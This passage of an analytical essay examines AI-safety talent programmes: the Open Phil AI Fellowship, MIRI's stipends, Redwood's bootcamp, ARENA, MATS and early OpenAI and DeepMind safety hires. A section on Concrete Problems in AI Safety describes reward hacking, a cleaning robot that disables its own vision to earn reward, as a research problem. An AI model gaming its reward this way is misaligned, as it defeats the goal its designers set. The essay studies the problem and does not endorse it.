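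Karnofsky and Olsson could both be right. If the fellowships were meant to win over talented people early, we would expect most fellows to have been working on something other than AI safety when they were chosen. But such a programme succeeds only if many of them later move into AI safety.

Four fellows give an idea of the range:

- Dan Hendrycks (2020) wanted to work out what safe AI requires. He was studying how models behave in unforeseen situations and how to measure whether they share human values. He went on to co-found the Center for AI Safety and to write about catastrophic risks from AI.
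- Aditi Raghunathan (2018) wanted to make machine learning provably reliable and fair, especially when someone is trying to fool it. She has continued to work on robustness as a professor at Carnegie Mellon.
- Lydia T. Liu (2019) studied the theory behind reliable learning algorithms and their long-term effects on society. She is now a professor at Princeton and still works on the social effects of machine learning.
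- Aidan Gomez (2019) was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of adjustable numbers, and he also took an interest in the ethics of machine learning. He co-founded Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses.

Hendrycks is the kind of researcher the foundation hoped for. Raghunathan's work could well be useful for safety, since reliability was one of Dewey's two priorities, but she might have done much the same work without any concern about catastrophe. Liu's research deals with harms that worry many people outside the AI-risk community. Gomez has spent most of his career making AI more capable and useful, so it is hard to count him as a recruit to safety.

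Later classes had more fellows who were already interested in alignment. None of the seven fellows' profiles from 2018 mentions aligning AI with human values or teaching it what people want. One of the eight from 2019 does, as do two of the ten from 2020, two of the five from 2021 and seven of the eleven from 2022. This count is crude because it reflects changes in vocabulary as well as in research. FLI's involvement explains only part of the increase, since the profiles of three of the six 2022 fellows it did not fund also mention one of these goals.

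Over five years, the fellowship seems to have moved from persuading machine learning students to work on safety towards supporting students who had already chosen it. The later fellows were more likely to do safety research afterwards, but also more likely to have done it even without the fellowship.

### Did the fellowship recruit anyone?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an evaluation of the fellowship. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that staff had completed an internal review of the AI grants and might summarise it publicly, but that was before the first class of fellows. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he described plans for a team that would assess the foundation's impact more independently. The effort was at an early stage, and he hoped to have a much better idea of the results in at least one or two areas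 by 2020, though he did not say that AI would be one of them.

Open Philanthropy published no explicit test for the fellowship, such as the share of fellows who should be working on catastrophic risk five years after they finished. This is a little surprising, because its grants to professors had come with explicit tests. It had said what would count against renewing Bengio's grant and had put a probability on CHAI's progress.

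Counting how many of the 41 fellows went into safety would overstate the programme's effect. At least seven of them had an adviser who was already a safety grantee or technical adviser of the foundation. Hendrycks, the fellowship's most visible success, was for example a student of Jacob Steinhardt, who had organised the safety workshop at ICML in 2016. Hendrycks was already working on safety when he won, so he would probably have stayed in the field without the fellowship. Gomez, whose work was much further from safety, did not move into the field.

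Even a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed out, like the one FLI could have made, would have given only a rough answer because the classes were so small. If 15 of the 41 fellows had taken up safety, against 10 of 41 runners-up, the fellowship would seem to have added five researchers, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Each extra researcher cost Open Philanthropy about $1.8 million if the true number was five, or about $600,000 if it was 15. The lower figure is roughly what Farquhar thought an industrial lab spent on one researcher in two years. Either price could be reasonable for someone who then works on safety for decades, and the money also paid for whatever useful research the fellows did as students.

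Karnofsky would probably object to judging the programme by averages. He described the foundation's approach as "hits-based giving", in which a funder tries many things and expects a few large successes to make up for the failures. On this view, one outstanding safety researcher could justify all five classes. That may be true, but only if the fellowship changed that researcher's career, and no published record identifies such a person.

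Fellows were free to choose their topics, which makes their choices more informative than those of FLI's grantees. A professor who promised FLI safety research had to deliver something that could pass for it, but a fellow could study poker or protein folding without breaking any rule, so a fellow who chose safety probably thought it worth doing. Applicants still had a reason to use the two-page statement to exaggerate their interest in safety, but they had little reason to keep pretending for five years.

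### The end of the programme

Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, invited applications in October 2021 on the same financial terms as before. These presumably produced the class of 2022, the latest in Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. In mid-2026 the programme page still described the fellowship as "on pause until further notice" and gave no reason.

The fellowship had five classes, a short run for a funder that set out to build a field. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had described steady, long-term support for growing fields as one of the things philanthropy is best placed to provide. The foundation kept funding the work, and in 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals*. Applicants had to propose safety research, whereas early fellows only had to be interested in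 AI's long-term effects.

### Two scholarships for "value-aligned" researchers

From the start, Open Philanthropy funded people already worried about AI risk as well as trying to persuade others. In 2018, the year of the first class of fellows, it recommended about $159,000 over two years in scholarships for two AI researchers. It described this as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". The funders use "value-aligned" to describe people who share their concern about long-term risk from AI.

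Dewey was responsible for both programmes. The scholarships were about $40,000 per person per year, which had to cover tuition, living costs and travel, while fellows received $50,000 a year plus tuition. The scholarships went to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, and Michael Cohen, a master's student at the Australian National University. The foundation called the money discretionary, a term Karnofsky had used for grants where a programme officer did not have to argue the full case. Perhaps the foundation thought that funding two students whose motives it already trusted needed less explanation.

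Both scholars were taking university degrees. People who wanted to leave a job for safety work needed a different kind of help. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018) describes a $150,000 grant that June for MIRI to retrain programmers and other technically skilled people. Together, the scholarships and this grant came to about a quarter of the cost of the first class of fellows.

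## MIRI's stipends for programmers to learn machine learning, and the courses that followed

MIRI's $150,000 grant of June 2018 was the simplest form of retraining. It paid people who already wanted to work on AI safety to leave their jobs for a few months and learn ML.

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI planned to offer "stipends, structure, and guidance", and expected each recipient to need three to six months. It also thought the stipends would make it easier for "aligned individuals" to quit their jobs.

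Buck Shlegeris, who had been a software engineer at PayPal before he joined MIRI, chose the recipients. In November 2019, when about half of his work was recruiting, he answered questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* and described the programme as three months of ML study. MIRI took no formal applications and told interested people to email him (MIRI 2018), so the programme has no acceptance rate to compare with those of the AI Fellowship or the FLI grants.

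One questioner asked whether the stipends were only for people already mostly sure they wanted to work on safety. Shlegeris said he was not looking for someone who was excited about ML and might take an interest in safety. He made a partial exception for a sceptic willing to spend a few months engaging seriously with the arguments. Groups such as Arkose later took on the separate job of persuading ML researchers.

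### Learning by repeating published experiments

The two recipients who had finished by November 2019 had both replicated several papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The joint OpenAI and DeepMind project that had excited Dewey in 2017 used this method, so it was sensible for a future safety researcher to learn it.

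A typical paper describes a learning algorithm and plots its score on some video games against how much it has practiced. To replicate the paper, a student writes the program from the description, trains it on the same games and checks whether the scores match. Papers often leave out details that matter, such as how to scale the rewards or how quickly to shrink the changes to the network during training. Luck also affects the scores, so the student has to train several copies from different random starting points before trusting the result.

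Much of the work is debugging. A mistake in an ordinary program often makes it crash or give an obviously wrong answer, but an AI system with one "tends to fail silently", as the newsletter Import AI (2018) put it. Suppose the student's program credits every reward to the action after the one that earned it. The program still runs, and its scores may rise for a while before levelling off at half the published figure. The student can't tell from the scores whether the cause is a bug, a poor setting or bad luck. One way to find out is to try the program on a task so easy that a correct version solves it in minutes, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then test each part separately.

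Someone who has done this several times can probably build and run experiments that other people have designed, which is much of a research engineer's job at an AI lab. Replication is weaker evidence that someone could be a research scientist, who decides which experiments are worth running. A student replicating a paper can check their results against the published score, which isn't possible in original research.

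### Three recipients

By November 2019 three people had received stipends, and Shlegeris had met all of them through his recruiting for MIRI. Of the two who had finished, one got a job in AI safety and the other took a job in data science and hoped to work on safety at some point. The third was still studying.

One success out of two is almost no evidence about the programme's success rate, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The evidence on learning is slightly better because both people managed the replications, but it is still compatible with a true rate as low as 16%. These intervals also assume that the recipients were a random sample of interested programmers, but Shlegeris had picked them.

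The two cases show that a technically able person could go from a stipend to a safety job. At least one did, and both learned enough to reproduce published research. Allowing three months was not absurd, given that Daniel Ziegler prepared for a job at OpenAI in six weeks.

But recruiters had already dealt with the two hardest parts of retraining before the stipends began. They had found people willing to change careers, and probably had a good idea of how well those people could program. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone offered the same stipend to the 400 members of the 80,000 Hours group. They also don't show what the recipients would have done without the money. A committed programmer with savings might have studied anyway, in which case the stipend let them keep some of their savings or change careers a few months earlier.

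The programme also grew slowly. MIRI made two grants within about three months of the award but only one more in the next 14 months. It did not publish the size of the stipends, but even at $80,000 a year, twice what Open Philanthropy gave its AI fellows to live on, $150,000 would have covered seven people for three months each. MIRI seems to have run short of suitable candidates, or of time to look for them, before it ran short of money.

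### MIRI's search for engineers

MIRI was also trying to hire programmers for itself at the time, mostly for work outside ML. Nate Soares, MIRI's leader, explained in late 2018 that it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method deep learning uses to adjust a neural network step by step. He thought systems built this way would be too opaque to align, and wanted new foundations that people could understand from the start.

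MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language built around mathematical functions. It often thought about this code in terms of type theory, a formal way of specifying what each part of a program accepts and produces. Soares wanted people as capable as a very good Google programmer, but they did not need a PhD, a background in ML or any research experience.

So MIRI was paying a few people to learn ML while advertising jobs that did not require it. The stipends make more sense as a service to other employers, and MIRI said its programmes were partly meant to increase the number of people doing alignment research anywhere. But Soares wrote that MIRI was focusing on research, not field-building. That may be one reason the stipends remained such a small part of its work.

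MIRI recruited mainly through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that taught reasoning skills. The workshops lasted four and a half days and admitted only people Shlegeris thought were probably good enough for MIRI to hire. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had worked on self-driving cars at Cruise, attended one and later joined MIRI's staff. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced another recruit, James Payor, who came from a software start-up and had won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students.

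MIRI had other ways to meet candidates, and they were becoming more popular. More than 170 people applied for the 30 places on its 2018 summer fellows programme with CFAR, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. But that programme was mostly for mathematicians, so its popularity did not solve the problem of finding engineers.

In November 2018 Shlegeris said that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but that ten over the next year was more likely. A year later, speaking only for himself, he estimated that it had hired around five, and he gave several reasons for the shortfall.

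The most important was that Shlegeris now wanted better programmers. He had come to think that small differences in ability led to large differences in output, because the work was abstract and the code relied on Haskell techniques that helped people who understood them and slowed down those who did not. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on. Shlegeris thought that with more management it might be able to hire people who were excellent in other ways.

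He had also become more selective about culture fit, meaning how well someone would do in such a self-directed place. MIRI had begun to use more internships and trials before making permanent offers, so hiring lagged behind the number of promising people he had met.

This weakens the case for retraining. MIRI described a shortage of exceptional people who could work without much supervision, and a few months of study would not have turned a good programmer into one. Shlegeris did say that learning Haskell and some type theory would help. He also suggested that it might be worth taking a Haskell job in the hope of joining MIRI later, though he felt awkward about recommending something useful to only one employer.

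He was right to be uneasy, because by October 2021 MIRI had discontinued the research programmes for which it needed these engineers. MIRI had also paid the workshops' direct costs and lent researchers to help run them, so they lost their main purpose too. Covid had already stopped in-person workshops. The five hires had counted as recruiting successes in 2019, but the work they joined to do ended within about two years. MIRI kept most of that research private, which makes it very hard for outsiders to judge its value.

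### Study grants and the Redwood bootcamp

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, also paid individuals to spend several months learning ML or alignment. These grants are easy to administer and let each person study whatever they most need. But recipients have no help with bugs that produce no error message, and nobody notices if they stop studying.

At 19, Shlegeris had moved to the United States to attend App Academy, an intensive course in web programming. The students lived on the floor of the office, programmed for most of the day, and could get help from someone nearby whenever they got stuck. After leaving MIRI, he helped start Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit that does AI safety research, and wanted to recreate that experience for ML.

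Redwood Research first ran its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp in January 2022, with 28 participants. They worked in pairs on programming exercises for about eight hours a day, building image classifiers and language models from scratch and later moving on to reinforcement learning. Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* invited applications for a second round that August, with room for about 40.

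The exercises were deliberately small, whereas MIRI's recipients had replicated whole papers. Shlegeris now thought people learned much faster by building small pieces and quickly checking whether they worked. Small exercises are a reasonable response to silent failure, because a bug is far easier to find in 30 lines of code than in a complete experiment. The main curriculum had little about alignment, since he believed safety research on ML systems required largely the same skills as other ML research.

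Participants had to be strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. Redwood strongly favoured applicants who wanted to work on alignment or on something else in effective altruism. It paid for travel, housing and food, but did not give the bootcamp's total cost or the exact number of applicants, only that there were many more applicants than places.

Redwood Research hired three of the 28 participants and offered a job to a fourth, who turned it down for a position outside alignment. It also hired three of the teaching assistants. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not take a job immediately, so Redwood made offers to perhaps four of the nine or so who could. That rate is high, but you would expect that from an employer that selected the participants itself and watched them work for three weeks.

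The best later estimate is a vague one from *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation between Shlegeris and Greenblatt that Redwood released in January 2026. Shlegeris said that many of the bootcamp's participants now worked on AI safety, "maybe the majority", but that in a lot of cases the bootcamp was obviously not the reason. He recalled about 40 participants in December 2021, while Redwood had reported 28 in January at the time. He may have been mixing up the two rounds, so it isn't clear which participants his estimate covers.

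He thought that about 70% of the motivation for the bootcamp was to help people already interested in safety get jobs and do them better. One clear exception was a young trader at a well-known firm who had had little contact with the AI-risk community and told the organisers he was very unlikely to give up his salary for safety work. By 2025 he was working on safety at an AI company. If the bootcamp helped change his mind, he may be a better example of its effect than several participants who had already planned to work on safety.

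Redwood's own early research shows the limits of this kind of training. The organisation was full of people who had come to ML through concern about AI risk. Shlegeris said its first large project, an attempt to make a text classifier extremely reliable, went "kind of surprisingly badly" and had little influence. He wished they had started with something that took a month. Ryan Greenblatt, who had come to Redwood to write material for the bootcamp and stayed as a researcher, blamed many of their later mistakes on poor judgement about how to direct research and when to give up. Exercises with known answers and replications of papers do not teach that judgement.

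### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, based part of its curriculum on Redwood's bootcamp. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, gave the program's aims as teaching technical skills, speeding up careers and helping participants form their own views about alignment. The eighth round of the course ran for five weeks in London in May and June 2026, with the first week optional. It covered neural networks, methods for understanding what happens inside them, reinforcement learning and tests of language models, and included a final project.

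ARENA received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous round. It gives the number of successful applicants as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure fits its other numbers better, because eight successful applicants could not come and 27 started. One left early and 26 finished, fewer than 5% of those who applied.

ARENA chose people partly for technical aptitude and partly for how likely they were to work on safety, since the skills it teaches are just as useful for making AI more capable. It advertised mainly where people who already knew about AI safety would see it. Eight of the 26 participants were already doing safety work or a safety fellowship, and another eight were doctoral students. Only one was a software engineer, the kind of person MIRI had designed its stipends for.

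At the end, six participants (23%) had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, all secured before the course began. Another six were applying for specific jobs, and two of these opportunities had come through the course. The others were applying more generally or planned to, apart from one who was going into a neighbouring field.

ARENA therefore could not claim any confirmed new safety jobs on the last day, though that was very early to check. Earlier rounds were similar. At the end of the fifth, ARENA reported eight participants with confirmed offers, most of whom had them before they arrived. In the sixth, it reported four people with offers and 23 who were applying or planning to.

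People who already had jobs may still have benefited, and some came because they expected the material to make them better at their work. If it did, the course usefully improved the field's existing researchers but did not recruit new ones.

The evidence on skills comes from the participants' own ratings. On a scale of ten, their average confidence rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 2.9 to 7.6 in their ability to build one standard type of learning agent. Participants surely learned a lot, but someone who has just spent a week on a subject may feel more capable than they are. ARENA asked them to reconsider their original ratings, which helps a little. It would be more convincing to repeat the coding test that applicants take, with some ML problems added, at the beginning and end of the course.

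Participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks on average to learn the same material alone, so by their estimate the course saved them an average of less than five weeks. One participant thought the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". If most would never have finished on their own, ARENA's effect was much greater than five weeks. The final-day survey can't show whether this is true, because people are not very good at predicting what they would have done without help.

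### MATS

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is larger and more advanced. Its fellows spend 12 weeks on research under an experienced mentor, so they get practice in the judgement that Redwood's early researchers lacked. MATS made offers to about 120 (5.5%) of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for its summer 2026 round.

According to MATS, each fellow received $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and help from a research manager. The two amounts alone come to about $3.2 million for 120 people, so the full cost must be considerably higher.

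The selection process for experimental research shows how far MATS has moved from teaching beginners. Half of an applicant's score is for research skills, 35% is for technical execution and 15% is for soft skills. MATS multiplies the research part by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects they want, by 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it is distant. An applicant who scores 80 on everything would total 80 with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. This makes sense if the aim is to get good research done in 12 weeks, but it also favours the people who were most likely to go into safety research without MATS.

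MATS had supported 446 fellows when it invited applications for summer 2026, and it says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. That share is high, but the surveys behind such claims leave a lot of room for error.

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Richards reports that 78% of those who replied were doing alignment work, with 49% employed or interning and 29% doing independent research, which could mean anything from a well-funded project to unpaid work between jobs. The share among everyone surveyed would be about 36% if all those who didn't reply had left the field, and about 90% if they had all stayed. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

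It is also hard to tell from some of the replies what MATS changed. MATS reports that one person had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a thesis. The programme may have redirected several years of that person's research, but it can't be credited with the PhD, because they were already training as a researcher.

A follow-up of one smaller group gave a lower figure. In 2024, MATS used surveys and interviews to follow up a group of 36 fellows who had stayed on for an extension after the main programme. About five months later, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some work related to it. Five months is not long to find a job, so the number may have risen since, but fellows who had continued into a second phase might have been expected to do better than average.

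The survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 replies, just over a quarter of the 446 fellows. MATS warns that the respondents are probably its more successful and engaged alumni, and recommends treating the results as an upper bound on its impact. In its written summary, MATS reports that roughly 50% to 80% or more of respondents in each group worked at AI safety organisations.

The accompanying table gives higher figures, from 83% to 100%. But it also lists all 18 respondents from the most recent group as working at a frontier lab (one of the companies that build the most advanced AI) and 94% of them as working for a safety organisation. Unless these categories overlap almost completely, some responses were miscoded, and the written summary is safer to rely on.

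Alumni also explained how MATS had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common answer, but the other three all concern persuading an employer to hire someone, and together they came up more than twice as often. A programme that mostly helps its fellows stand out from other applicants adds fewer people to the field than it places in jobs, because an employer with one vacancy would usually have hired someone else.

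### How many would have come anyway

The programmes measured such different things that their results are hard to compare.

| Programme | Applicants | Places | Known cost per person | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI stipends, 2018–19 | No formal applications | 3 | At most $50,000 | 1 of 2 finishers had a safety job |
| Redwood bootcamp, January 2022 | Many more than places | 28 | Unknown | "Maybe the majority" in safety by 2026 |
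| ARENA, summer 2026 | 571 | 27 | Unknown | 6 of 26 had safety jobs, all from before the course |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 | About 120 | $27,000 plus housing, meals and travel | About 80% of earlier alumni in safety or security |

The estimate of MIRI's cost assumes that MIRI spent the whole grant on three people. ARENA thanks Coefficient Giving for its support, but a reader of one of ARENA's earlier impact reports complained that it gave no budget, so the course could not be compared with its alternatives.

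Adding the programmes' successes together would count some people more than once. Of 218 MATS alumni whose careers are publicly traceable, 33 had already completed another fellowship, and seven people had gone directly between ARENA and MATS. If one of them now works at a safety organisation, both programmes can include that person in their results, though the field has gained only one researcher. Attending both ARENA and MATS may still be sensible for the student, who learns to program ML systems at ARENA and to do research at MATS.

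The number of applicants has changed more than anything else since 2018. MIRI found three people for its stipends in 17 months, while MATS turned away about 2,000 for a single summer. The rejected applicants make it possible to estimate how many people would do AI safety work without a fellowship, because about 600 reached the last stage of selection and some of them must have been nearly as good as those admitted.

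Suppose that 80% of the 120 people with offers go on to work in safety, and that 60% of equally strong applicants do so without MATS. The programme then adds 24 people to the field, at about $135,000 each in stipends and computing. If 75% of those applicants do so without MATS, the programme adds only six people, at $540,000 each, though its reported success rate is still 80%.

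## Who took the early safety jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind

OpenAI and DeepMind filled their first safety posts before anyone had set up a bootcamp to train candidates. OpenAI had about 55 staff in July 2017, when Wiblin interviewed Amodei for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. There were so few people that we can ask of each one whether concern about AI risk or skill in ML came first.

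Two papers give a slightly larger group to trace. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out an agenda for research on accidents in ML systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported the joint OpenAI and DeepMind experiments that had excited Dewey. Ten people wrote the two papers, and Amodei and Christiano worked on both. Not all ten held safety jobs; Jacob Steinhardt, for example, was still at Stanford.

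### Concern or skill first

The table draws on interviews, meeting records and the papers. For seven of the ten people, these sources don't establish whether the person became concerned about AI risk before or after becoming skilled in ML.

| Person | Paper | Concern first | ML first | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Both | Debated AI risk with MIRI in 2013, while a biophysicist | | |
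| Paul Christiano | Both | Developed mathematics from a 2012 MIRI workshop before turning to ML | | |
| Jan Leike | 2017 | Took an interest in about 2012, before his ML doctorate | | |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2016 | | | Computer science student and effective altruist by 2013 |
| Chris Olah | 2016 | | | Went to Google without attending college |
| Tom Brown | 2017 | | | Built web start-ups before he worked in ML |
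| John Schulman | 2016 | | | At OpenAI by June 2016 |
| Dan Mané | 2016 | | | At Google Brain by June 2016 |
| Miljan Martic | 2017 | | | At DeepMind by June 2017 |
| Shane Legg | 2017 | | | Co-founded DeepMind, so nobody had to recruit him |

Amodei is hard to classify as either someone worried about AI risk who retrained or an ML researcher who was persuaded. According to MIRI (2014), he attended a meeting about its strategy in October 2013 as one of three members of the effective altruism community, along with Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky. He had not yet taken his ML jobs at Baidu and Google. But in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), he traced his interest in safety to those jobs. He had noticed that a speech recogniser could do almost as well as a person on clear recordings of Americans without accents, then fail badly on accented or noisy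 speech. He added that he had known about the warnings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky for a while.

Both accounts can be true, because at the 2013 meeting Amodei argued against much of what MIRI believed. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. Amodei was debating AI risk before he worked in ML, but the worry he acted on seems to have come from systems he had worked with. One could reasonably move him to the "ML first" column.

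That column may be empty partly because some people left more records than others. People who argued with MIRI in 2013 appear in its transcripts, but an ML researcher who first took safety seriously after talking to a colleague in 2015 probably left no record of it.

The result is clearer for OpenAI's safety team. Both of its members in July 2017 had been involved with MIRI's questions by 2013. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the transcript of the October meeting, "Paul", evidently Christiano, was writing up the mathematics from the workshop for a journal.

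The three people in the "concern first" column came from the AI-risk community but trained at universities and technology companies. None had learned ML on a programme for people worried about AI risk. Amodei did a PhD in physics and then worked on speech recognition at Baidu. Christiano did a PhD in theoretical computer science, and Leike did one in ML.

### Turning safety worries into machine learning problems

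The people at the 2013 meeting also disagreed about how to interest academics in safety. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50% to 80% solved before handing it to anyone else.

Three months later, in notes from MIRI (2014), Steinhardt suggested telling researchers that badly engineered systems cause harm and that people were relying more and more on autonomous ones. Researchers would then see the need to prevent unacceptable software errors. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, had once drafted a similar pitch but said that some people weren't excited about it.

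Amodei and colleagues made much the same pitch in 2016. They wrote about accidents, in which a designer has a goal in mind but the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. ML researchers usually express a system's goal as an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing. The designer may choose the wrong formula, or the right one may be impractical to evaluate often, for example because it requires a person's judgement. Even with the right formula, a system may do harm while learning or because its training data were poor.

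The paper divides these failures into five problems and illustrates them with a robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it can't ask about every object.
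- Safe exploration: the robot experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office, and its methods are dangerous in a factory.

Like Yudkowsky's AI, the reward-hacking robot does well on a badly chosen measure. But a researcher in 2016 could build a simple version of the robot and experiment on it.

Side effects show how far the restatement went. A designer can easily penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything it shouldn't break. One idea is to penalise any change to the room, measured as the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between its present state sᵢ and its initial state s₀. But the robot would then try to stop other people from changing the room too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. That solves the problem with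 other people, but suddenly doing nothing is not passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as constantly changing or as not changing at all.

A researcher could start on this problem without any opinion about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues argued that discussing accidents did not require extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion too speculative.

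This suited the people they wanted to reach. Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. When they described their own work, they brought up control, transparency and bias. A recruiter could offer one of the five problems to the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey without first persuading them that long-term risk deserved their time.

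One of FLI's 2015 grants supported Christiano's part of the work. Like several others, it went to someone already worried about AI risk.

Restating safety problems as ML problems also made it easier for researchers to relabel their existing work as safety research. Amodei told jefftk (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017) that the most valuable safety research was also useful for present-day problems, and that people could do it like any other ML research. Relabelling was easiest on topics that ML researchers already studied. Amodei and colleagues found plenty of earlier ML research on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking. A researcher's first paper on side effects is therefore better evidence that they changed direction than a first safety paper on distributional shift.

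The vocabulary spread. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the list of problems "commonly cited" and compares three of them with real cases to find what such frameworks miss. But citing a paper takes little effort, so the original paper's popularity is weak evidence of how many researchers it recruited.

### From an agenda to an experiment

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues built a working system for goals that nobody knows how to write down. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A neural network called the reward predictor learned to score the clips in a way that explained the answers. If its total scores for the two clips are L and R, the basic formula for the chance that a person prefers the left one is:

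P(left) = eᴸ / (eᴸ + eᴿ)

If the left clip scores 2 and the right clip scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the left is about 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more likely. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a high predicted score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it was unclear how to write a formula that rewarded one.

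The introduction mentions worries about misalignment in one sentence, citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. Otherwise it is an ordinary reinforcement learning paper, and the team presented it at NIPS. To do more work like this, the labs needed people with new ideas about how to train AI systems and people who could get several neural networks to learn at once.

### Leike's case for a PhD

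Jan Leike said in March 2018 that DeepMind's safety team wanted more people with an ML PhD or equivalent experience but could not find enough who were also excited about safety (*Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He recommended the PhD to anyone in a position to get one.

The year before, Amodei had said that he wanted people with a very strong background in ML and a deep interest in safety. He thought that plenty of people had the interest but too few had the skill, whereas Leike said that too few had both. OpenAI did not lower its ML standards for applicants who wanted to work on safety.

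Training more researchers through PhDs was slow, since a PhD took five or six years in the United States, or three or four in Europe after a master's degree. Competition for places was fierce, partly because few professors remained to train students. Many had presumably left for the companies that wanted more trained researchers.

Leike still thought the degree was a better route than hurrying into safety before building up skills, as he often saw some people in the AI-risk community do. Those who tried to become independent safety researchers early tended not to be very successful. He cared less about the degree than about the research skills that usually came with it.

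Leike's career supports this. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he recalled that he was working on software verification when he became interested in AGI safety. For his PhD he proved theorems about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run. Once deep reinforcement learning began to work, he found his theoretical tools were of little use for it and moved to experiments. His PhD had taught him to do research, but not the kind DeepMind hired him for.

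Leike also said that anyone who could do ML research already had all the skills needed for safety research. That favours persuading ML researchers, but he was speaking to the audience of 80,000 Hours, many of whom already cared about AI risk. For them, his advice amounted to very long retraining.

### What Ziegler brought to his six weeks

Daniel Ziegler took a much faster path. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that he came to AI safety through effective altruism while studying computer science at MIT. Stanford admitted him to an ML PhD although he had little ML experience, and he went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research plan that he thought would make a big difference to safety.

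After a couple of months off, Ziegler decided to apply for engineering jobs and spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning that Josh Achiam of the safety team had compiled. He and a housemate read one or two papers a day and picked a handful to replicate.

The two kept different hours, so at least one of them was programming or debugging for about 16 hours a day. They typically needed two days to get the basics of a paper working. When they tried to match the published scores, they could spend more than a week on one paper and still fall short. Once, they compared their program with OpenAI's published code and found differences in how the programs prepared images from Atari games, which affected the score more than the bugs they had fixed.

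MIRI and OpenAI both offered Ziegler a job. He joined OpenAI in May 2018 as the safety team's first research engineer, though he described his knowledge at the end of the six weeks as "definitely pretty shaky".

He spent about six weeks preparing for interviews, but that figure understates his training. He had studied computer science for years, and as an undergraduate he had helped to prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. That work got him into Stanford in a subject he hardly knew. He could also afford months without a salary, and he had advice from the leader of the team he wanted to join.

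Few programmers could study at his pace. If he averaged 60 hours a week, he studied for 360 hours in six weeks. Someone with a full-time job and eight free hours a week would need 45 weeks to do as much, and probably wouldn't have an equally committed housemate to help find bugs.

Ziegler doubted that many people had tried his approach and expected it to take most people longer. His case is good evidence that a strong computer science graduate with some research experience could become useful to a safety team within months, but very weak evidence that a physicist who programs occasionally could do the same.

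### Olsson's change of career

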